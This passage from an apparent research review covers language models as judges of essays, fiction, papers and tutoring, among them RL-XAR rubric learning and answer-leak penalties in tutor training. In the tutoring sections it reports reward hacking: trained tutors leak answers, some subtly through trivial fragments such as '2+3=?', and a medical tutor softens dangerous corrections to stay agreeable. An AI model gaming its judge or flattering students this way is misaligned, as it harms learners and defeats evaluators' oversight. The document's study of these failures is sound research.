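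κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/25.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that people scored i and the model scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The difference between the two scores is squared, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Automated scoring in real tests is usually required to reach 0.70, and two human raters of these essays typically reach 0.745.

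None of the 18 open models reached 0.70 agreement with a human rater on a sample of 1,000 essays. The best got 0.604 and the median was 0.481. Claude Fable 5.1 got 0.748, but it graded only 50 essays, and the error range is 0.59 to 0.85. The best current models may therefore already agree with a human rater as well as a second human would.

The open models' main fault was crowding their scores into the middle of the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. A school using such a model to find its best writers, or the students who most needed help, would miss nearly all of them.

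The models also cared much less about length than people did. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to convert length into a score, with no language model involved, and got a kappa of 0.688. Counting words had beaten every open model. Combining length with the average score m of the three best models raised the kappa to 0.758. In one version, the formula was

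s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 ln(number of words),

with cut-offs at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03 between the six marks. If all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, s came to about 3.7, which earned a 4. The human score for that essay was 5.

This is an easy way to match human scores, but it brings back the weakness of Page's program. A student who doubles the length of an essay without changing the models' ratings of it adds 1.39 × ln 2 ≈ 0.96 to s, which is usually worth a whole mark. It is also unclear how far the models were wrong to give length less weight than the human raters did. In a school test, longer essays may have better developed arguments, or tired raters may be impressed by a full page. If raters overvalue length, some of the disagreement between them and the models is due to the raters' error.

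Models show a similar pattern when marking university essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tested 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and chose the best one for each model. All the chosen prompts stated how often each grade usually occurred, and GPT-5.4's also included an instruction not to give too many marks in the middle of the scale. All three models still overrated the weakest work and underrated the strongest. Averaging their marks didn't help, because they made the same error.

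Agreement varied widely between the universities. The best method had a weighted kappa of 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the best single model at Cambridge and the worst at Manchester Metropolitan, so a university can't rely on another university's test. Inconsistent human marking may partly explain the poor agreement, since earlier studies of university marking found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. But the models' marks also followed linguistic features such as vocabulary and sentence structure more closely than the human marks did. Critics have long made the same complaint about e-rater.

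That habit matters less when the test measures command of the language. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), automated scorers outperformed human raters on every metric for French certification essays, and showed no sign of bias by gender, first language or task in the main set of essays. When human raters disagreed about an essay, however, the scorers still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to use other information as well.

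Bias can also differ between parts of a rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models were especially strict about mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation. This may be because human raters adjust their expectations when they know something about the student, while a model without this information may hold everyone to the standard of an ideal native speaker. A single correction to the total score would not fix this strictness about mechanics for students writing in a second language.

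### Errors in state examinations

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests since December 2023, and people review about a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools made 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026, three times as many as the year before. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores. Rescoring also improved the official ratings of 11 districts and campuses, according to Menchaca (2026) in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*.

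Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up on appeal, and people had given 42%. That doesn't show that the computers were less accurate. If people had originally scored only about a quarter of the appealed answers, their scores went up at a higher rate than the computers' did, though people may also have scored the harder answers. The state says scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

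A technical fault caused an AI system to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts in 2025, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed that some of her school's scores looked wrong, and an administrator there re-rated one essay from 0 to 6 out of 7. People also score 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it included about 140 of the misscored essays, too few among 75,000 to change the average agreement between human and AI scores much. Checking the largest disagreements one by one would have been more likely to expose the fault.

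Neither case is much of a test of language models. Texas officials say their engine is not generative AI, and the Massachusetts system learned from essays that people had already scored. But a state that switched to a language model would face the same problem of finding a few badly wrong scores among many reasonable ones, and it would still depend on teachers who had read the essays.

### Stories, and whose taste counts

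Stories lack the official rubrics used for school essays. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues worked with creative-writing experts to develop 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality, structure and the complexity of characters. Experts then applied the tests to 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 85% of the tests, and the best model's stories passed about 30%. When language models applied the same tests, their verdicts showed no positive correlation with the experts'. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool built with professional writers, cites these results as the situation in late 2023 and notes that models' creative writing has since improved.

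The judges look better in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which compares them with ordinary readers. The benchmark has 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and it treats the story with more upvotes as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the readers 73% of the time, while small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. These figures are from mid-2025, so newer judges may do better.

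Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the story pairs. They required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear difference in upvotes within each pair. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. A judge trained without this last step strongly preferred longer stories. Having the trained judges reason before giving a verdict lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%, although explicit reasoning often helps in mathematics.

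Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. These are merits, but a literary editor might look for others. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Twenty-eight experts and 131 lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the models had trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62%. The lay readers preferred the AI passages in both conditions.

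A judge that always agreed with the lay readers would therefore have been wrong, by the experts' standard, about most of the first set of passages. LitBench cannot reveal this failure because its standard is popularity. The experts' verdicts also have limits. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which describes the same design, the passages were at most 450 words long, so they couldn't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. The expert judges were also the competing writers, though nobody judged their own work. Some experts told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that discovering their preference for AI prose had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

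### Does training give the writer and the judge the same taste?

Training language models to follow instructions and produce answers that people like tends to make their writing more predictable. If the same training also made them prefer predictable writing as judges, they would mark an original story down for its originality. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The first version in each family is a base model, which only predicts text. The second has learned to imitate example answers, and the third has learned from pairs of answers which kind people prefer. OLMo-2 also has a fourth version, trained further on tasks with checkable answers.

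Each of the seven versions wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as a very short story about the last phone call ever made. A separate model then read each story and assigned a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The story's surprise score was

−(1/T) Σ ln p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. For Zephyr, the average score fell from 2.105 for the base model's stories to 1.581 after the first stage of training. In terms of probability, the reader gave the actual next token a typical chance of about 12% in the base model's stories and 21% in the trained model's. Surprise fell by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's trained versions and by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's. The reader came from the other family, so this was not just a model finding its own phrases familiar.

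Next, each version judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed the judge both stories and an unfinished sentence about which response was better, then measured how likely the model was to continue with "A" or "B". They used this method instead of asking for a written verdict because base models don't reliably follow instructions. They repeated it with the stories in reverse order, averaged the two results, and estimated how much the judge's choice depended on predictability with length held fixed.

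Training barely changed this preference. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. The true increase could be larger, up to about 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Even 5 points would be small compared with how much the writing had changed.

The wording of the question turned out to matter far more. To check that the judges were competent, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired intact stories with copies whose words they had put in random order. They then recorded how often each judge preferred the intact story:

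| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation training | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitation training | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

When the question was about creativity, every trained judge failed. Most tended to choose whichever text came first, but Zephyr, after imitation training, confidently preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text had any value. Such a judge would presumably rate a BABEL essay highly. Training also increased the judges' preference for longer stories on this question.

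These results come from ten prompts and from models with 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. With so few prompts, even the upper limits on the change in taste may be too low. A much larger judge might have no trouble with the word "creative", which anyone can check by scrambling a few stories. The competence check was also easy. Even when asked which story was better, no judge reliably detected that a story had been written for a different prompt.

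Another problem is that each pair contained stories from two stages of training. Models from later stages write more predictably, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories by better-trained models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build fairer pairs from a single model, but the methods that made stories less predictable also made some of them incoherent. One story introduced a river on a map and then described it as gone for centuries. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. A judge with the same preference might therefore be choosing the better stories in those pairs.

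### When judges prefer the model's version

A more direct test of a judge's taste is to have it choose between model-written prose and good published prose. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, did this with computer-science papers. They removed one section from each paper (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion), and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote a replacement of about the same length from the rest of the paper. The same two models then judged which version was better, without a rubric and with each pair shown in both orders.

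The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because the models judged each other's work. With a standard rubric, the model's section scored higher every time.

The way the rubric was written explains much of this. A language model was instructed to list the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section for that particular paper must convey. Suppose a paper has five findings, and the rubric gives two points for mentioning each in the conclusion. A human author decides that only one of them changes how people should think about the subject, and spends the whole conclusion on it. That conclusion gets 2 out of 10. A model that fits all five into the same number of words gets 10, although readers have just seen them and may not need them again. Li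 and colleagues found that such checklists rewarded summarizing the whole paper in every section. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had a similar flaw.

It is less clear that the rubric-free judges were wrong. Li and colleagues assume that the published sections are better, but they report no test in which people compared them with the sections by GPT-5.6 or Opus. Many computer scientists write badly, so some of the models' introductions may have been improvements. The assumption is more plausible for the 13 papers Li and colleagues used to develop their own rubrics, because these were selected as the best-written of 400, although a language model made the selection.

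### Learning a rubric from published writing

Their remedy is called RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It takes published expert writing as the standard and looks for criteria that rank it above a model's attempt at the same passage:

1. Developers collect good human writing and split each example into a context and a passage to fill in.
2. The model they want to improve writes its own version of each passage.
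3. A language model reads only the context and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. A judge uses it to score both versions, and the average human score minus the average model score is the gap.
4. Another model, the optimizer, reads the gap and the judge's comments on the worst failures. It then rewrites the general instructions for producing rubrics so as to widen the gap, and this repeats for several rounds.
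5. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model, with scores under the best rubrics as the reward.
6. The process returns to step 2 with the improved writer, and stops when the optimizer can no longer find a gap.

In the first trial, the optimizer worked with 32 sections from eight papers, and Li and colleagues checked its progress on 20 sections from five others. On a ten-point scale, the gap on these other papers began at −4.2, so the initial rubrics strongly favored the model. It became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. (These end points differ by less than 2.76, probably because they come from a different round than the peak.)

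The new instructions told the rubric writer to reward sections that serve their own purpose and leave out what belongs elsewhere. Li and colleagues then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on sections from 561 papers. They scaled the scores so that the published section always got 10. After one round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. But on a second set, which the optimizer built to find the model's remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from the 10.4 it would have scored before training. The model had learned to satisfy the first rubrics partly at the expense of other qualities.

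A second round of training fixed this, and the model then scored 11.3 and 10.4 on the two sets. On a third set, which it never trained on, it scored 9.6, up from 8.4 before training and level with Claude 5.5 Opus. So repeating the process seems essential. The method also depends on a capable judge. Qwen3.5-27B, used as the judge, still ranked model-written stories and encyclopedia sections above the human ones, even with the learned rubrics.

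Li and colleagues also compared the trained model with the original Qwen3.5-27B. Both models wrote sections for Li and colleagues' own papers. The researchers read these without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. If the two models were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 760 tries, so the choice of readers is a bigger concern than luck. They knew the papers better than anyone, but they had also designed the training and knew that the original model tended to write miniature papers, so they could probably guess which section was which. Independent researchers in the same field would have been better judges. The test also doesn't show whether the trained model writes as well as people do, because it only compared the two models with each other.

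### Quality or the marks of human authorship?

The optimizer's goal is to separate human text from model text, and it can use any reliable difference between them, whether or not that difference relates to quality. If the human authors had all used British spelling and the model American, a rubric that rewarded British spelling would have produced a large gap. Li and colleagues instructed the optimizer to widen the gap through differences in quality, not superficial tells, but an instruction doesn't guarantee this.

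The rubrics do seem to capture some quality. Much of what the optimizer learned is advice a good editor might give, such as cutting anything that doesn't serve the section. Human sections also outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, 0.95 when it was average and 0.37 when it was poor. A rubric that only detected human authorship would have given all three groups about the same advantage. But a language model had sorted the papers by quality, so the pattern may show only that two model-based measures agree.

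Other rules look more like the habits of a few authors. The learned instructions forbid exact numerical results in an abstract and cap the score for a single violation. The abstract of Rangel and Davalos's paper would lose a lot of credit for giving several kappas to three decimal places, although many readers want those figures. The optimizer learned from only eight papers, so a rule that fits all of them can easily be wrong for others.

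The second set of rubrics gave GPT-5.6 a score of 11.5 and placed seven of the nine other models in the comparison above the human authors, so it clearly wasn't detecting human authorship in general. The first and third sets placed the human authors above nearly all of these models, and if they were right, the second set wasn't a good general measure of quality either. It seems mostly to have measured the faults that one model had after one round of training.

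Li and colleagues also trained the model to continue stories by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes, which raised its rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2. The human sentences in these stories averaged 17 words. The model's averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, and its semicolons went from far too few to too many. The model had apparently learned that long sentences sound literary and made its own too long. When Li and colleagues added a simple program to the reward to compare such features with those of the human text, the average sentence shortened to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the judge had evidently not penalized the longer sentences.

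A judge can avoid rewarding authorship by learning from good and bad examples, regardless of who wrote them. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, took a similar approach to Chinese holiday greetings. Their judge learned to distinguish good greetings from bad ones, and human evaluators rated 95% of the resulting model's greetings for common occasions as excellent, up from 58% before training. But the test data defined a good greeting by how often people clicked on it or copied it, so this approach rewards popularity instead.

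The passages from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment would make a better test, because experts preferred the AI passage in some comparisons and the human passage in others. A rubric that measures quality should favor whichever passage the experts preferred, while one that detects authorship would favor the human passage every time. This test will matter more as models improve, because once a model writes better than the experts it learns from, RL-XAR will train it to write worse.

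### Rubric-free judges as a yardstick

These results also raise doubts about Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence that training on rubrics can make answers worse, because that evidence came from a panel of models judging without a rubric. If rubric-free judges also prefer machine prose to good published prose, their judgments cannot establish which answer is better.

Their conclusion probably still holds. Both of the answers they compared came from models, so a general preference for machine prose wouldn't obviously favor either one. The panel also preferred the shorter answers, although judges are usually biased towards longer ones. But if training made every essay smoother and more like typical chatbot prose, a rubric-free judge might keep rating the essays higher while good human readers liked them less and less.

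A history department could test a judge for this bias by giving it a few published essays that the department's teachers admire, mixed with essays by a language model on the same subjects. If the judge consistently prefers the model's essays and the teachers don't, the department should not use that judge to decide whether its students' writing is improving.

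## Judging tutoring: lesson transcripts and what students learn

Researchers can check a language-model judge's ratings of tutoring by testing whether students learn most from the lessons it rates highest. For example, students can take a test without the tutor's help a week after the lesson. For essays and stories, researchers can only compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings.

A lesson can look good without teaching much. A tutor might lead a student through an equation with patient questions, and the student might answer them all correctly. But the tutor chose each step, so the student may not know how to start the next equation alone.

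In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated the teaching in some way, but only 10 measured how much people learned, and only one met the review's standard for showing that learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the others examined one component of a tutor and were not presented as evidence of learning.

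### Turning good tutoring into criteria

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a set of 192 conversations in which a student has just made a mistake in mathematics. It includes 1,596 replies written by seven language models and human tutors. Annotators rated each reply on eight criteria. A good reply identifies the mistake, locates it, withholds the answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, and makes the next step clear. It also fits what the student has said, sounds encouraging and sounds human.

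In one conversation, a student says that 5 × 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 × 10 is 50, not 5 × 6, and asks the student to try again. The tutor recognizes the mistake and gives the student something to do without revealing the answer.

Maurya and colleagues used annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science and did not require teaching experience. The annotators judged that the largest Llama model recognized the mistake in 94% of its replies and expert human tutors in 76% of theirs. They also rated the model higher at locating the mistake and giving guidance, and judged that five of the seven models sounded human more often than the human experts did. The models may have been better, but an expert may have a good reason not to point out a mistake at once, and tutors get no credit for waiting under these criteria.

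Maurya and colleagues also tried two small language models as judges. On most criteria, their scores correlated negatively with the human ratings. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, report much better results from a competition in which more than 50 teams built automatic judges. For four of the criteria, the judges had to predict whether people had labeled a reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no":

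| Criterion | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Best accuracy | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the mistake | 73.6% | 88.0% | 0.72 |
| Locating the mistake | 58.1% | 76.8% | 0.60 |
| Giving guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 0.58 |
| Making the next step clear | 49.2% | 75.6% | 0.71 |

Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight, so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rare ones. On recognizing mistakes, the best judge avoided 54% of the errors that would come from always giving the most common label. On guidance, probably the closest of the four to actual teaching, it avoided only 37%. These results are from mid-2025, and current models may do better.

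The judges had particular trouble with expert human tutors, mislabeling 37% of their replies across all teams, compared with 20% of GPT-4's. In a separate part of the competition, where programs had to identify which of nine tutors had written a reply, the best program was right 97% of the time. A judge could therefore get many labels right by recognizing each tutor's style, but it would then do worse on a tutor it had never seen.

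Comparisons with experienced tutors show a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model and eight people with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring mathematics rated replies. The model's ratings correlated with the tutors' at 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was. A reply's usefulness, unlike its warmth, depends on what the student does next, so the words alone don't show it.

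In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that distinguishes expert tutors' replies from novices' with high accuracy. This may be an easy test, because novices in MRBench made the next step clear in under 2% of their replies, while experts did so in 76%. A judge could therefore separate the two groups without being able to rank two competent tutors. Macina and colleagues also found that models that solve problems well do not necessarily teach them well.

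Other benchmarks use separate criteria for each case. *MMTutorBench* (2025) gives every problem its own rubric, which penalizes a tutor for presenting the full solution. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws its rubrics from published case studies of students with learning and behavioral difficulties. When it had to write a reply, the best of 11 models satisfied a criterion in only 55.8% of cases. Models did better when they could pick a strategy from a list, so a model may be able to identify the right strategy but still fail to write a suitable reply to a particular child.

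### Training a tutor against a judge

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model to tutor by having it talk with another language model that played the student. At the end of each conversation, the tutor received the reward

r = r_sol + λ(r_ped − 1).

Here r_sol is the share of the simulated student's final answers that are correct. Model judges check the conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, and r_ped is 1 if they all accept it and 0 otherwise. A rejection lowers the tutor's reward by λ. If the student gets 75% of its answers right and λ is 0.5, the reward is 0.75 if the conversation is accepted and 0.25 if it is rejected. Leaking the answer therefore increases the reward only if it raises r_sol by more than λ, or if the judges miss the leak.

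A judge from a different model family then measured how often the trained tutors leaked answers:

| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away. Tutors with low penalties also learned to do this more subtly, by reducing the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?" and letting the student finish it. When λ is 1 or more, a leak that the training judges detect can't increase the tutor's reward, because the success rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. The remaining leaks must therefore come from incomplete training or from cases that the training judges accepted and the outside judge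 did not.

The simulated student in this experiment did not learn anything, because it was a fixed model. It answered with the conversation in its context, so copying a leaked answer counted as success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their tutors on real students.

The top tutor also differed between the two measures. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model trained for teaching, got the highest score from MathTutorBench's reward model and leaked answers in only 0.9% of conversations. But it raised the simulated student's success by just 4.3 points. It may have given too little help, or a real student might have learned more from it than the simulated one did.

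Adak and colleagues warn that simulated students tend to flatter the tutor. The students may act confused about things they know, or share the judge's preferences. Teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive, so a tutor trained on such students gets no practice with bored ones.

Later work has tried to close the loopholes. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards the normalized learning gain, (after − before)/(1 − before), so a student who goes from 40% to 70% has achieved half of the possible improvement. A model judge also fails any conversation in which the tutor says something false or gives away the solution, including by leaving the student only trivial work. This rules out the "2+3=?" trick only if the judge notices it.

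Rewarding a pleasant manner had a more dangerous effect in medicine. In *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), early versions of a tutor for groups of medical students sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a student proposed something dangerous, apparently to stay agreeable. When the reward depended on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor also revealed the diagnosis too soon. The developers responded with a veto for unsafe replies and a rubric that penalizes giving the answer away.

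### When every step is good but the lesson is bad

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, studied lesson plans instead of conversations. Each plan had five activities, and for each activity the tutor made five choices, such as how much support to give. Fixed tables based on theories of learning scored every choice from −1 to 1. The plan's score was

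S = (1/5) Σ s(aᵢ, c),

where aᵢ is the i-th activity and c describes the learner. Nothing in this formula compares one activity with another, and c stays the same throughout, as if the learner never made any progress. The highest-scoring plan therefore repeats the single best activity five times.

The researchers trained an open model on plans with the highest possible scores. On the 30 cases where the original tutor had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But ratings by 31 people with education degrees, who didn't know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. The raters who complained that the new plans were monotonous gave especially low marks.

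The new plans also came with stock descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner, which probably explains part of the fall. The repetition was already in the training examples, so the study shows what a perfect score looks like but doesn't show what trial-and-error training would produce.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can still be unsafe to optimize. That is plausible, but their own measure may not have been valid. Before training, its scores had no clear relation to the educators' ratings, and the educators rated the 30 plans it scored lowest about as highly as the eight it scored highest. But the educators gave nearly every original plan a 4 or 5, so a real relation would have been hard to detect.

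A model judge could detect the repetition if it read the whole plan, but not if it rated each reply separately and averaged the results. Most of the tutoring benchmarks evaluate single replies. When the researchers changed the scoring so that the learner advanced during the plan, the repetitive plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07.

### Trials that tested students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

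KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test. Students with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but scored no better on the test than those without AI.

A judge that rated these sessions by how many problems students solved would have wrongly rated both kinds of AI above working alone. The trial gives some support to the rule against revealing answers, since the version that followed it avoided the harm. But students who used that version didn't learn more than students who had no tutor.

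*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a more favorable trial, which Google ran with the mathematics platform Eedi in five British secondary schools. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. When they made a mistake, 91 of them received a written hint and 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

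After a chat with LearnLM, students corrected their mistake 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. Both kinds of chat had a much smaller lead over hints on the first question of the next topic, which students got right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The human tutors' lead over hints fell from about 26 points to less than 5, so getting the same question right a minute later is evidently poor evidence of learning.

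LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the new topic is promising but uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The trial did not test whether the benefit lasted. It also tested LearnLM only with a qualified teacher supervising, although the teachers sent 76.4% of its messages with at most a character or two changed.

Other recent trials also found benefits. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI during one study session raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and that a smaller gain remained a week later. Students' assessments of what they knew did not change, so researchers relying on those assessments would have missed the effect. *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor and an hour with a human tutor produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admission test for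 graduate schools. Neither kind of tutor had access to the final test in advance, so they could not teach to its questions.

### Does a judge's score predict learning?

None of these studies shows that a model judge's rating of a tutor predicts how much real students learn. Only the trials measured learning, and none of them tested a judge as the benchmarks did.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, came closest. A language model rated how much help 14,637 chatbot replies gave 203 students in a university course, using a five-level scale from no real help to a complete solution. Lee and colleagues then tested whether the average level a student received helped predict scores on three exams taken without AI, after accounting for earlier grades and the kinds of requests students made. The level of help explained only another one to two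 percent of the variation in scores, and none of the three results was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against such a measure. More than 95% of the replies were explanations or complete solutions, so there were hardly any hints to compare them with. The samples were also small. If the effect estimated for the second exam were real, a study with 173 students would fail to detect it about two times in three. Finally, the scale measures how much help a tutor gives, not how good the help is.

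The best evidence that lesson transcripts can contain some information about learning comes from human teachers. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) used automatic classifiers to count certain teaching moves in elementary mathematics lessons, such as building on a student's idea. Each additional instance of this move per seven and a half minutes was associated with a 12% of a standard deviation increase in a teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much their students improve on tests beyond what earlier results would predict. However, a classifier that counts moves is much simpler than a judge of quality, and the study did not show that the moves caused the improvement.

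Such correlations are hard to interpret because a transcript also records the student's half of the conversation. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) found that, in one set of algebra dialogues, the tutor move most strongly associated with students finishing correctly was confirming that they were right. Tutors presumably confirmed answers because the students were already doing well. A judge could mistakenly give a tutor credit for having a strong student.

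Tutors may also change their behavior once they know what the judge counts. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), student tutors who received automated feedback used more of the recommended moves, and their learners reasoned aloud more. That is a good sign, but the counts show only whether a move occurred, not whether it was done well, so a tutor who asks "Why do you think so?" after every answer and ignores the replies would still get credit for the move.

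In a convincing test, researchers would randomly assign students to tutors that the judge rates differently, then give all the students an unaided exam some weeks later. If two tutors' students differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 800 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One pair of tutors would be weak evidence about the judge in general, so they would have to repeat the comparison with many pairs. That would be expensive, but Bastani and colleagues' trial was already larger than one such comparison.

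Some developers already combine model ratings of teaching with measures of real students' performance, as in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026). *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) checks whether programming students acted on a tutor's feedback and applied it correctly in their next attempt, an intermediate measure that is easier to collect. This at least depends on what students do, though a student can apply a correction without understanding it.

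### Curiosity and trust

A judge that predicted exam scores perfectly would still not measure some of what good tutors do, such as making students want to continue with a subject. A student can do well on every algebra test and decide never to take mathematics again, just as the child in MacIntyre's example, who plays chess for candy, might become a strong player and still quit when the candy runs out.

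The tutors in the Eedi trial noticed things that the test scores didn't show. They praised LearnLM's questions but said they often continued after a student had lost patience. One described LearnLM probing a correct answer further while the child was thinking, "Can I go now?" Tutors made 44.3% of their edits because of pacing. A judge that couldn't detect the student's irritation might have given each of LearnLM's questions full marks.

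Trust builds over many lessons, so a single transcript may show little of it. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Another tutor thought that LearnLM's emojis seemed fake and that students could tell. A judge could rate both the greeting and the emojis as friendly, because it would have no information about which the student found sincere.

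More trust in a tutor isn't always better. A medical student who trusts a tutor that avoids awkward corrections is worse off than one who doubts it. Students need to trust the tutor when it is right and question it when it is wrong. A school could test whether they do by having the tutor make an occasional deliberate mistake, with the students' prior consent.

Curiosity is easier to observe outside the lesson. A school could record whether students try optional problems, ask questions that go beyond the assignment, or choose the subject again the next year. These measures are crude, and students would soon learn to ask extra questions if they got marks for it, so the measures are probably more useful if the school never uses them to set anyone's grade or pay.

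## Judging science: peer review and research proposals

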